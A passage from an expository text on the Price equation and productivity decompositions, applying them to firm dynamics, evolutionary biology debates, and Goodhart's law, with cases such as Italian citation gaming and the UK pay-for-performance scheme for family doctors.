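| Griliches and Regev | 0.625 | 0.594 | none | 1.031 | 2.25 |
| Melitz and Polanec | 0.667 | 0.583 | none | 1 | 2.25 |

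The separate baselines are an improvement if we want to know how the average would look without the new or closed firms. But the covariance term can change even when there is no selection. Suppose that one firm has 80% of an industry and another has 20%, and both start with a productivity of 10. The large firm improves to 12 and neither share changes. The weighted mean rises by 1.6, entirely because the large firm improved. The unweighted mean rises by only 1, so Melitz and Polanec's formula puts the other 0.6 in the covariance term, which they describe as reallocation of market share. The Price equation gives a selection term of zero.

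None of these formulas uses ancestry. If we had counted one of D's successors as D itself and the other as a new lab, Foster and colleagues' formula would have given an entry term of ¼ × (9 − 5) = 1 and no between or cross terms. An economist working from a business register would count the second lab as a new firm, while a biologist would count it as D's offspring and as evidence that selection favored D.

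### What the formulas show for real industries

Foster and colleagues applied their own formula, and a version of Griliches and Regev's, to census records of US manufacturing plants from 1977 and 1987. They measured labor productivity (output per hour) and multifactor productivity (output relative to labor, capital and materials combined). In the average industry, labor productivity rose by about 21% over the decade and multifactor productivity by about 10%. The table gives each term's share of the rise. Net entry combines the entry and exit terms.

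| Measure and weights | Formula | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor, by output | Foster and colleagues | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Multifactor, by output | Griliches and Regev | 65% | 10% | none | 25% |
| Labor, by hours worked | Foster and colleagues | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Labor, by hours worked | Griliches and Regev | 70% | 0% | none | 30% |

Net entry accounts for at least a quarter of the growth in every row. This is slightly more than the entrants' 21% share of output, because the plants that opened were considerably more productive than those that closed. The within share varies much more, from 48% to 77%, mainly because the cross term is large and changes sign.

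Errors in the data could produce this pattern. If a plant overstates its output one year, both its productivity and its share of output look too high, which creates a positive cross term. If it overstates hours worked, its productivity looks too low and its share of hours looks too high, which creates a negative one. Griliches and Regev's formula is less sensitive to such errors because it averages the shares. But some of the pattern is real. Steel plants shed workers in the early 1980s and became more productive. The average steel worker was at a plant with 7,000 workers in 1980 and at one with 4,000 by 1985. Steel's cross term for output per hour was −23% of growth. Averaging conceals this kind of restructuring along with the errors, so it is better to report the cross term separately, as Foster and colleagues prefer.

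The choice of formula can determine whether continuing firms appear to have improved or got worse. Foster and colleagues also studied US car repair shops, whose output per worker rose by 2.4% from 1987 to 1992. Their own formula gives a within contribution of +2.4 percentage points, while Griliches and Regev's gives −1.2. The difference comes from a cross term of −7.3 points, which is negative because shops that raised output per worker tended to cut staff. Both formulas attribute about 2.7 points to net entry, mostly because very unproductive shops closed.

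The agreement on net entry does not hold up so well in an economy that is growing fast. Melitz and Polanec compared the formulas on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, after the country's market reforms. Labor productivity rose by 50.3 log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm and are close to percentages when changes are small. Their figures imply this division:

| Formula | Within | Shifts among survivors, including any cross term | Entry | Exit |
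|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | 31.6 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Griliches and Regev | 31.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| Melitz and Polanec | 32.9 | 12.0 | −2.3 | 7.7 |

The within term is nearly the same in each row, at a little over 60% of the total, but the rows differ in how they divide the rest. New firms were less productive than surviving firms, so Melitz and Polanec's formula gives them a small negative contribution. The other two formulas give them a positive contribution because productivity had risen throughout the industry since 1995. Melitz and Polanec's estimate for shifts among survivors is also at least three times as large as the others. It rises to about 16 points out of 48.7 when they use productivity itself instead of its logarithm.

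### The effect of the time span

In Slovenia, the three formulas nearly agree over a single year. For 1995–1996, they give entry contributions between −2.2 and −2.9 points. They differ more over longer periods because the earlier mean becomes a less suitable baseline for firms that opened later.

A longer span also makes the entry and exit terms larger, whichever formula is used. In the studies of US manufacturing that Foster and colleagues review, plants that opened during the past year had about 1% of employment, while those that opened during the past ten years had 26%. A new plant's improvement after its first year counts as within-firm change in yearly data, but as part of entry over a ten-year span. Foster and colleagues found that young plants improve faster than average and that the least productive of them tend to close. A ten-year entry term therefore combines the quality of new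 plants, their later learning and selection among them. Griliches and Regev found that Israeli firms that closed were already less productive several years before, so the measured effect of exit also depends on when the observations begin.

The business cycle also affects the within share. From 1977 to 1982, a period that ended in a severe slump, the within share of US multifactor productivity growth was −9% by Foster and colleagues' formula and 49% by Griliches and Regev's. In the recovery of 1982 to 1987, the shares were 52% and 78%. By both formulas, then, there was less improvement within plants in the slump, though the size of the difference depends on the formula.

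These differences make it hard to compare countries. Foster and colleagues' review puts the within share of US multifactor productivity growth between 1977 and 1987 at 23% when measured over five-year intervals and 54% when measured over the full ten years. The share is 94% for Taiwan (1981–1991) and 100% for Colombia (1978–1986). For labor productivity in Israel, it is 83%. We can't conclude that selection was stronger in American industry, because the Colombian study used yearly changes and the studies differ in their weights.

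The measure of productivity may hide some of the effect of selection. Two reviews covering 25 countries found little gain from reallocation and a lot from improvement within plants. Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2015), in *Exploring Reallocation's Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth*, argue that this result may be an artifact. The formulas derived from Baily, Hulten and Campbell's use output per worker as a proxy for what one more worker would add. A plant full of machinery can have high output per worker even if another worker would add more elsewhere.

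### Recent studies and incomplete records

Alais and Scott (2025), in *Productivity slowdown and firm demographics*, studied French firms from 2003 to 2022 with a new formula that separates entry, exit, learning and reallocation. The firms that closed were still among the least productive, but new firms became less productive over the period, so turnover contributed less to growth. Shifts of labor between firms reduced average productivity. Selection among firms can therefore lower productivity, just as selection among the labs spread careless methods.

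The result also depends on how researchers group the firms. In US manufacturing, growth in output per hour fell from about 3.5% a year in 1987–2007 to almost nothing in 2010–2022. In *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) divided the firms in each industry into leaders (the top 10%) and followers. When they ranked firms by employment or revenue, productivity growth slowed in both groups. When they ranked them by productivity, followers accounted for 88% of the slowdown. But the most productive firms are mostly small, and they change from one period to the next, so the productivity ranking partly reflects changes in which firms belong to each group. Their main calculation also covers only continuing firms, which amounts to assuming that entering and exiting firms had the same productivity growth as the rest.

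Plants counted as entrants may not be new. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) applies Melitz and Polanec's formula to China's state-owned plants from 1999 to 2008. Improvement within surviving plants accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in capital productivity and 61% of the rise in labor productivity. Entry accounts for 28% and 26%, but the entrants include older plants that had just come into state ownership or into the sample. In *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026) show that applying the standard formulas to a sample biases even the estimated split between change within firms and shifts among them. For common sample designs, they can correct the bias by treating each term as a quantity to estimate. In Indian data, the correction changes the measured contribution of firm turnover to productivity growth.

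## Whether the two terms can be read as causes

We can compute the selection term exactly and still not know why some units gained share. Among the four labs it is 1.5, because labs with more positive findings left more successors. It would be 1.5 whether the findings attracted students, a large grant paid for both the findings and the students, or those labs were lucky.

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *for* a trait, where the trait causes its bearers to leave more successors, from selection *of* a trait, where its bearers leave more successors for any reason. The Price equation measures only selection of a trait, but Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, warn that biologists often treat its two terms as separate causal processes. They write that splitting a change into the two terms looks like sorting the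 money in a purse into coins and notes, while asking what selection contributed is more like asking where the money came from.

### Van Veelen's criticism and Gardner's defense

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has criticized uses of the equation since 2005. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), he argues that its generality comes at a cost, because the terms lose their meaning. His later work makes the complaint more precise. So far, we have summarized the relation between fitness and z by the slope of a straight line, but we could also fit a curve, such as w = α + β₁z + β₂z². Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that any such model gives an exact formula, provided it includes a constant and a linear term:

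Cov(w, z) = β₁Var(z) for the straight line

Cov(w, z) = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(z, z²) for the curve

He calls the whole family the generalized Price equation. Every member balances for every set of records, so balancing is no reason to prefer one formula over another.

To show the danger, van Veelen simulated 27,500 parents with genetic scores from 0 to 1. Each parent's expected number of offspring was 1 plus the square of its score, so the true β₁ was 0 and the true β₂ was 1. Fitting a curve gave estimates of 0.040 and 0.944, close to the true values. Fitting a straight line gave a β₁ of 0.984, and the equation still balanced. The line's slope also depends on how the parents' scores are distributed. If the scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the slope would have been about 0.5, even though the score would have affected offspring in the same way. The forecast for the four labs assumed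 a constant slope of 0.3 successors per finding, so it would fail if the true relation were curved.

Gardner defends the equation as a general definition of selection. A model of a particular population can't provide one, because its assumptions don't hold everywhere. In Gardner's view, a general definition helps biologists organize their models and check whether two models that look different describe the same process.

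Gardner's reply answers part of the criticism. The selection term is the same whichever line or curve we fit, so we can divide up a past change without choosing a model. Van Veelen also agreed with a reviewer that only the coefficient form of his equation, not the covariance form, is really more general than Price's. But the reply does not help someone who takes the slope to mean that each extra finding brings a lab 0.3 more successors. Van Veelen proposes choosing among models with ordinary statistical tests. These can reveal the shape of the relation, but even a curve that fits well may leave out the real cause.

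### Frank's product rule and Fisher's theorem

In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank argues that the split is descriptive until we add an assumption about what stays fixed. When we applied the product rule to each lab's contribution earlier, we multiplied the change in share by the lab's old number of findings, and the change in findings by its new share. We could equally have used the new number of findings and the old share. Both versions are exact, so we can't tell from the algebra which one isolates the effect of selection.

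Frank's main example is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. It concerns the average number of offspring, W̄. (Relative fitness would not do here, because it always averages 1.) A regression predicts each individual's number of offspring from its genes. The coefficient bᵢ, which Fisher called the average effect of gene i, is the difference in offspring associated with carrying that gene when the other genes stay the same. If pᵢ is the frequency of gene i and b₀ is the regression's constant, then

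W̄ = b₀ + Σ bᵢpᵢ

ΔW̄ = Σ bᵢΔpᵢ + (Δb₀ + Σ pᵢ′Δbᵢ)

Fisher attributed the first sum to natural selection and the part in brackets to changes in the genetic and external environment.

Suppose half of a population carries a certain gene. Carriers leave 1.2 offspring on average and the others leave 0.8, so W̄ is 1 and b is 0.4. If offspring are exact copies, the gene's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the first sum is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Food then becomes scarcer, and both types leave 0.1 fewer offspring. The new average is (0.6 × 1.1) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.94. Average fitness has fallen by 0.06, which Fisher would divide into a gain of 0.04 from natural selection and a loss of 0.10 from the environment.

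Fisher's theorem states that the first sum always equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variance of the number of offspring predicted by the regression. In the example, the predicted number is 0.2 above average for half the population and 0.2 below average for the other half, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. To prove the general case, let g be the predicted number of offspring and let its initial average be 1. Each Δpᵢ is the covariance between carrying gene i and fitness w, so the sum is Cov(g, w). The errors of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with its predictions, so this covariance equals Var(g).

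Fisher's theorem gives the change in average fitness that would have occurred if the gene frequencies had changed as they did but the genes' average effects had stayed the same. Because a variance can't be negative, many readers took the theorem to mean that natural selection always raises average fitness. Fisher's book opens with the sentence "Natural Selection is not Evolution." According to Frank, Fisher protested in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness.

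We can reasonably object to this choice of question. If the carriers eat more, their spread may have caused the food shortage. In that case, natural selection lowered average fitness indirectly, but Fisher's method still attributes the whole loss to the environment. Price and the mathematician Warren Ewens both worked out what Fisher had meant, and both disputed his definition of natural selection. Frank thinks the disagreement cannot be settled, because the two sides want to know different things. Economists who study wage gaps, for instance, usually care more about the second part.

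For the labs, the selection term of 1.5 is the rise we would have seen if shares had changed as they did but every successor had copied its parent. To call it the effect of selection, we have to assume that shares would have changed the same way even if methods had not. This is doubtful if labs are gaming the count. If lab D gained a second successor only because it was already loosening its methods, there would also have been less selection without the loosening.

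### Removing one cause at a time

Okasha and Otsuka test the causal reading by imagining a population without one of the two causes. For the four labs with imperfect copies, removing within-unit change lowers the rise from 2.25 to 1.5. Within-unit change therefore made a difference of 0.75, which equals the within-unit term.

To remove selection instead, we imagine that each lab leaves exactly one successor. This requires a guess about lab A, which left none. If A's successor had copied it exactly, the mean would have risen by (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, so selection made a difference of 1.75. If A's successor had reported 5 findings instead of 2, the mean would have risen by 1.25, and selection would have made a difference of only 1. We can't determine from the records which figure is right, because A closed.

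Even if we assume that A's successor would have been an exact copy, the two differences add up to 2.5, which is more than the whole change. A longer form of the Price equation shows why:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, Δz) + E(Δz)

The difference selection makes is the sum of the first two terms, and the difference within-unit change makes is the sum of the last two. Both sums include Cov(w, Δz), which is 0.25 here, the same as the cross term in Foster and colleagues' formula. The two causes have separate contributions that add up to the total change only when this covariance is zero.

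These thought experiments also assume that we can change one cause without affecting the other. Okasha and Otsuka show this assumption in a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects. In their basic graph, a parent's value affects both its fitness and its offspring's value, and fitness affects neither value. They contrast this with a gene that increases fertility but also leads its carriers to move to a place with high radiation, which reduces survival and causes mutations. The move affects both fitness and what the offspring inherit, so the terms no longer represent separate mechanisms. A lab could have a similar problem if an industry contract paid for more students but also required faster, looser methods. Okasha and Otsuka conclude that no causal split is correct for every population.

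Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that they raise the problem of hidden common causes and then set it aside for simplicity. This gap is serious because researchers rarely know everything that affects both survival and change. Glymour also rejects their counterfactuals and prefers partial derivatives, which give the effect of a small change in one quantity while the others stay fixed. But *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* notes that the justification for drawing causal conclusions from such expressions may remain vague. Partial derivatives also need an assumption about which quantities can change independently.

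### Traits that accompany the real cause

Birds that lay early in the season usually raise more young, and laying date is partly heritable, yet birds often don't evolve to lay earlier. Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, explain that a favorable environment puts some birds in better condition. Those birds both lay earlier and have more offspring, so early laying covaries with reproductive success without causing it.

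The biologists Lande and Arnold published the standard remedy in 1983, a regression of relative fitness on several traits at once. Each trait's coefficient, which biologists call its selection gradient, estimates how fitness varies with that trait when the other measured traits stay the same. For two traits, z and u, the selection term for z becomes

Cov(w, z) = β(z)Var(z) + β(u)Cov(z, u)

The first part is direct selection on z. The second arises because z tends to accompany u.

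Suppose the four labs have 2, 4, 4 and 6 students. Each lab's relative fitness (0, 1, 1 and 2) is then half its number of students, minus 1. The regression gives a coefficient of 0.5 for students and zero for findings. The covariance between findings and students is 3, so the indirect part is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is the whole selection term. If having many students produces both findings and future lab heads, making D report fewer findings would not have reduced its number of successors.

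The regression would give the same result if findings attracted students, who later founded labs. Findings would then be a real cause of success, but the regression would not show their effect because it holds the number of students constant. To interpret the zero, we need to know whether students lead to findings or the reverse. The remedy also works only for measured causes. Without data on the birds' condition, a researcher studying laying dates would still mistake early laying for the cause. Language models call for similar caution because they can acquire traits in training that merely accompany the rewarded ones.

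### Chance survival in small populations

Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, considers a population of two parents. One carries a gene and has two offspring, and the other lacks the gene and has none. The selection term is 0.5, and the slope of offspring number on the gene suggests that the gene adds two offspring, but two individuals are too few to support that conclusion.

With only four labs, luck could still plausibly produce a large selection term. Suppose each new lab's founder comes from one of the four old labs at random and copies its methods exactly. Of the 256 equally likely outcomes, 35 (about 14%) produce a selection term of 1.5 or more. With 400 labs and the same mix of counts, the selection term would typically differ from zero by only about 0.1, and luck would almost never produce a value of 1.5.

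Complete records don't remove this uncertainty. Van Veelen compares two genetic disorders, one affecting one in a thousand people and the other one in a million. Suppose we have data on everyone born with either disorder in the UK from 2000 to 2005. The data would include a few thousand people with the common disorder, enough to estimate a new patient's chance of reaching adulthood. They may include fewer than five with the rare one, so we would know exactly how many of those patients survived but couldn't say much about the next patient's chance.

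Gardner responds by defining fitness as an expected value, averaged over possible outcomes. In the random lottery, each lab has an expected relative fitness of 1, so selection in this sense is zero and the observed rise is due to luck. This settles the definition, but van Veelen's criticism still holds in practice, because records contain actual numbers of successors, and estimating the expected numbers takes many units and a statistical model.

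If we only want to know how much of a past rise came from changes in labs' shares, the answer is 1.5 whether or not those changes were due to luck. Luck can also make a proxy drift away from its goal. But the cause matters if we want to predict or prevent further drift. If the drift was due to luck, we have no reason to expect more of it in the same direction, or to expect a change in hiring rules to stop it.

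### Groups that benefit from their members

A herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow deer if fast deer escape more predators. Herd speed then covaries with herd success, even if each deer's survival depends only on its own speed. The biologist George Williams called this a fortuitous group benefit, as opposed to a trait that evolved because it helped the group. Okasha and Otsuka use the example to show that the group-level covariance in the nested formula is not by itself evidence of selection acting on groups. The absence of that covariance doesn't rule out group selection either, because effects at the two levels can cancel.

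The usual remedy is contextual analysis, which regresses each individual's fitness on both its own trait and its group's average. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* uses a regression of the same form for social behavior, with the average gene frequency of an animal's social partners as the second variable. If only a deer's own speed affects its fitness, the coefficient for the herd's average speed will be zero.

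In the earlier example with two universities, labs A and B belonged to one and C and D to the other. Selection between universities accounted for 1 of the 1.5 points. Let Z be the average number of findings at a lab's university, which is 3 for A and B and 7 for C and D. A contextual analysis gives

w = 0.5z − 0.25Z − 0.25

A lab leaves half a successor more for each extra finding of its own and a quarter of a successor fewer for each extra finding in its university's average. Lab C has two more findings than lab B, which goes with one more successor, but its university's average is four higher, which goes with one fewer, so each lab leaves one successor. The second university gained share because of the labs it contained, even though a lab with a given number of findings left fewer successors there.

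This formula and the one based on numbers of students both fit the four labs perfectly, so we would need more labs, or an experiment, to choose between them.

Gardner objects that contextual analysis does not measure group selection in the traditional sense, because it still treats the individual as the unit whose fitness counts. This is mainly a disagreement about what "group selection" should mean. For a funder deciding whether to reform universities or labs, the coefficient for the university is more useful than the covariance between universities, provided the regression includes the right causes.

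Groups do sometimes affect what evolves. In *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, Doekes and Hermsen (2024) simulated individuals that could help their neighbors at a cost to themselves. They formed colonies, and colonies with more helpers were more likely to split and found new ones. Selection favored helping in the population as a whole, but within small areas it favored those who helped less. Selection on helping was negative within areas with a radius of up to about four times the range of the help, so even the sign of the local term depends on the scale we choose. When Doekes and Hermsen moved everyone to a random position at each step, helping did not evolve, which is direct evidence that the spatial structure was a cause.

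## Splitting the gap between a proxy and its goal

So far, we have applied the Price equation only to the proxy, the number of positive findings. A higher count does no harm if the number of findings that hold up rises just as much. To explain why a proxy has drifted from its goal, we need to split the change in the gap between them into selection effects and within-unit change.

The Price equation works for any number we can record for every unit, and the gap is such a number. Let h be a unit's goal score, so that its gap is g = z − h. (In Fisher's theorem, g stood for something else.) Putting g in place of z gives

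Δḡ = Cov(w, g) + E(wΔg)

The selection term is positive when units with large gaps gain share. The within-unit term is positive when units, or their successors, widen their own gaps on average. This split is the Price equation applied to the gap, so it holds for any set of records, whether or not anyone gamed the proxy. It helps to organize evidence about gaming, but it is not an established test for gaming.

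### The gap in the four labs

In the example with imperfect copies, suppose that 3 of the 5 findings from B's successor hold up, and that 4 findings from each of the other new labs do.

| Lab | Gap (g) | Relative fitness (w) | Successors' gap | Change (Δg) | w × g | w × Δg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
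| D | 8 − 4 = 4 | 2 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Mean of the four | 1.75 | 1 | | | 2.75 | 0.75 |

The mean gap doubles, from 1.75 to (2 + 2 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 3.5. The selection term is 2.75 − 1.75 = 1.0, and the within-unit term is 0.75.

Since the gap is the proxy minus the goal, we can also get each of its terms by subtracting the goal's term from the proxy's:

| Quantity | Selection | Within-unit | Total change |
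|---|---|---|---|
| Positive findings (proxy) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Findings that hold up (goal) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Selection raised the goal as well as the gap, because labs with more positive findings also tended to have more that hold up. The average lab now produces 3.75 sound findings, up from 3.25. The changes between parents and successors added nothing to the goal, since none of the extra findings hold up. The overall result is better for a funder who counts sound findings per lab but worse for a reader who picks a finding at random, because only 15 of 29 now hold up, compared with 13 of 20 before.

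### Proxies and goals on different scales

The labs are an easy case because both scores count findings. If the proxy is a school's average test score and the goal is what its pupils earn as adults, we have to decide how many test points a given difference in earnings is worth, and this choice affects the split. Let one unit of the goal be worth k points of the proxy, so that g = z − kh. For the four labs, the selection term is then 1.5 − 0.5k, and the within-unit term is 0.75 whatever k is. If k were 3 instead of 1, the selection term would be zero, and the gap would seem to have widened entirely within the labs.

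We can avoid this choice by using the correlation between proxy and goal, which doesn't depend on the scale of either. The correlation is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The ordinary Price equation applies only to averages of values that belong to single units, so it doesn't apply to the correlation.

Frank and Godsoe (2020), in *The generalized Price equation*, extend the split to other statistics. (Van Veelen uses the same name for a different formula.) Let f be any statistic that we can calculate from the units' shares, q, and their values, z. Then

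Δf = [f(q′, z) − f(q, z)] + [f(q′, z′) − f(q′, z)]

The first bracket is the change in f when the shares change but the values stay the same, and the second is the further change when the values change too. The formula is exact for any f because f(q′, z) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If f is a mean, the brackets are the usual selection and within-unit terms. Frank and Godsoe use the harmonic mean and an index of biological diversity as examples.

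To apply the formula to a proxy and its goal, we let each unit have two values, z and h. For the four labs, this gives:

| Statistic | Old shares, old values | New shares, old values | New shares, new values | Selection part | Within-unit part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 | +1.0 | +0.75 |
| Share of findings that hold up | 65.0% | 57.7% | 51.7% | −7.3 points | −6.0 points |
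| Covariance of proxy and goal | 1.75 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | −1.125 | −0.0625 |
| Correlation of proxy and goal | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.07 | −0.14 |

Selection accounts for 95% of the fall in the covariance but only about a third of the fall in the correlation. When lab A closes and D doubles its share, the labs become more alike on both scores, which shrinks the covariance even where the proxy still ranks them correctly. The correlation adjusts for this narrower spread, so it falls less from the change in the mix of labs than from D's successors reporting extra findings that do not hold up. A claim that selection caused a proxy's decline is therefore incomplete unless it names both the statistic and the unit.

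Much of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law concerns only the first bracket. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* keeps only the cases with the highest proxy scores, say the top 1%, and calculates the correlation between proxy and goal among them, without changing any case's values. The paper calls the result weak Goodhart if this correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative. In the worst case, infinite Goodhart, the expected goal score falls without limit.

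Selecting on a proxy can still improve the goal when the correlation between them is near zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers a normally distributed goal and gap. Suppose they are independent, and the goal has a variance of 3 and the gap a variance of 1. On average, three-quarters of any advantage in the proxy then reflects the goal, so a case 4 points above the mean on the proxy will be about 3 points better on the goal, and one 40 points above will be about 30 points better. Yet the cases at the very top have almost identical proxy scores, so the correlation between proxy and goal among them approaches zero. The paper calls this benign Goodhart. It occurs whenever the goal varies more than the gap, even if the two are correlated.

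### Four ways for the gap to widen

It is tempting to treat the selection term as agentless degradation and the within-unit term as gaming. The first two histories of the imaginary labs fit this reading, since one involved succession without gaming and the other involved labs that cut corners. But the two terms depend only on shares and values, while gaming depends on why people acted. All four combinations are possible:

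| Term | Nobody acts to raise the score | Someone acts to raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Survival of inflated units | Choosing who is counted |
| Within-unit | Drift, copying, or selection among a unit's parts | Deliberate score-raising |

The survival of units with inflated proxies keeps widening the gap only if the inflation is heritable. Luck in the model of Talyigás and colleagues is not heritable. The individuals that reproduce are luckier than average, so the selection term for the gap is positive. Their offspring have only average luck, so the within-unit term is negative and, on average, cancels the selection term. A negative within-unit term therefore doesn't prove that any unit has started inflating its proxy less.

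Choosing who is counted also affects the selection term. Suppose a dean has to report the average output of the original four labs and leaves out A, which has the lowest count. Each of the other three then makes up a third of the reported population instead of a quarter. The average rises from 5 findings to 6, and the mean gap rises from 1.75 to 2.33. Both changes are entirely due to selection, because no lab has changed. The mean goal score also rises, from 3.25 to 3.67, although the labs have produced no extra science. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for such cases with their "non-causal cobra effect", in which an incentive leads an agent to worsen a proxy by selection instead of by intervening in its causes.

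Now suppose a funder closes lab A because they sincerely believe that few positive findings mean poor research. The shares change exactly as they did for the dean, and both terms are the same. We can't tell from the calculation that the funder is using the proxy to pursue the goal while the dean wants a better score.

The within-unit term can also be large without any gaming. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulates a population of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learns from five singers of the previous generation. Nettle tracks how unpredictable the songs are in three versions of the simulation:

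- Singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who on average reproduce what they hear. The selection term is negative and the within-unit term is about zero.
- Learners choose their teachers at random but forget some details and fill in something more predictable. The selection term is about zero and the within-unit term is negative.
- Singers of complex songs have more prestige and attract more learners, who simplify what they hear. The selection term is positive, but the within-unit term is negative and larger.

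The three graphs of average complexity show almost the same steady decline. In the last version, songs become simpler even though selection favors complex ones. Students in a lab could likewise forget a tedious check that their mentor always made. If the check mostly caught false positives, forgetting it would raise the count and widen the gap, though no student wanted a higher count. Nettle lists memory lapses, limited attention and learning biases, as well as deliberate strategies, as reasons people alter what they learn in consistent directions.

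The remaining case is deliberate score-raising, as when a lab drops its checks to publish more. Not every deliberate change is gaming. For example, a lab that buys a better instrument may report more findings, all of them sound, which adds to the within-unit term for the proxy but not to the within-unit term for the gap. Competition can also make people work harder, and *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* includes this effect in its model alongside the selection of practices.

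One history can involve several of these mechanisms. Suppose D's founder cut corners on purpose before our records begin, so that D's gap is already 4 when they start. When D leaves two successors, its inflated score adds to the selection term, even though the inflation began as gaming. The successors may keep using the same shortcuts in good faith.

### How the choice of unit matters

Lab D, from the earlier example, has two lines of research, and its successors spend more time on the second. Suppose each line would yield 4 sound findings if it took up all the lab's time. The first line would then have a gap of 6 − 4 = 2 and the second a gap of 10 − 4 = 6. If the lines get equal time, D's gap is 4. If the second line gets 75% of the time, the gap is (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 6) = 5. The whole increase comes from selection between the lines.

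We can also group the labs into two universities again, with A and B in the first and C and D in the second. The same rise of 1.75 in the mean gap then divides as follows:

| Unit | Selection | Within-unit |
|---|---|---|
| Line of research | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Lab | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| University | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Whole field | 0 | 1.75 |

Using larger units here puts more of the change into the within-unit term, and if the whole field is the only unit, the selection term is zero. The classification of the dean's trick also depends on the units. If the units are labs, the dean is choosing who is counted, but if they are universities, one university has deliberately raised its own average score, which is a within-unit change.

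Choosing a different unit can move a case between the rows of the four-way table, but not between the columns, because people's reasons for acting stay the same.

To identify gaming, we need evidence that someone changed their behavior because high scores were rewarded, and that the goal did not rise as much as the score. We can't infer either from the sizes of the two terms.

### A jump when the incentive is announced

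It usually takes time for some labs to replace others. Suppose that two of 100 equal labs close in a year, two others each start an exact copy of themselves, and all gaps lie between 0 and 4. Selection can then raise the mean gap by at most 2 × 4 / 100 = 0.08. If the mean gap rises by much more than that in the year a funder announces a reward, most of the rise must come from something other than selection.

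This test needs several measurements from before the announcement to establish the earlier trend, and preferably a comparison group that the incentive doesn't affect. It also needs a list of units made before the announcement, because leaving units out of the count can change an average immediately.

In Italy, for example, a 2010 reform required candidates for professorships in the sciences to meet thresholds on two of three indicators: articles, citations, and the h-index, which combines the first two. Self-citations counted. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) measured the percentage of each country's citations that came from publications with an author in the same country. This captures both self-citation and groups of compatriots who agree to cite one another. From 2000 to 2008, Italy's figure rose by 1.8 percentage points, close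 to the average of 1.2 for the G10 group of rich countries. From 2008 to 2016, it rose by 8.3 points, against an average of 4.0. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* also finds that Italy is the only G10 country with an anomalous trend, starting in 2010.

The rise began slightly before the new rules took effect. Baccini and colleagues explain that researchers cite papers from earlier years, so a new citation habit also raises the figures for those years. They rule out a surge in international collaboration, which would have had a similar effect. They have no direct evidence against the possibility that Italian researchers narrowed their topics, but find it implausible that this happened in most fields at once and only in Italy.

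The national figures could also reflect selection among researchers, because the thresholds may have favored those who already cited themselves often, though this would probably take longer. Baccini and colleagues cite a study of four Italian research areas by Seeber and colleagues, which found that scientists who needed to pass the thresholds for a post or promotion cited themselves significantly more after 2010. This is more direct evidence that researchers responded to the incentive. Neither study measured the quality of the research, so they are stronger evidence that researchers responded than that the gap between proxy and goal widened.

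### A reversal when the incentive ends

If units raise their scores to earn a reward, the scores should fall when the reward stops. Labs that grew because of inherited loose methods would keep using those methods, and the careful labs that closed would not come back. A quick reversal therefore suggests that existing units were responding to the reward, though the reversal may not restore the goal. John and colleagues recount that when Hanoi stopped paying for rat tails, residents released the rats they had been breeding, and the rat population surged.

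The UK has a longer record of starting and stopping such rewards. In 2004 it began paying family doctors according to more than 150 indicators of quality, and these payments initially made up 20–25% of a practice's income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and compared the indicators with their earlier trends. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

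| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Never paid for | 0.0 | −1.9 |

Some indicators had already departed from their trends in the year before payments began, when doctors knew what the scheme would reward. The results of stopping payments are easier to interpret than those of starting them, because recorded quality was stable before payments stopped but was already rising, for other reasons, when they began.

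A comparison group strengthens the evidence. Scotland ended the scheme in 2016 while England kept it, so *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) could compare 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones. This design accounts for changes that affected both countries, but it works only if doctors keep recording the same information after the payments end.

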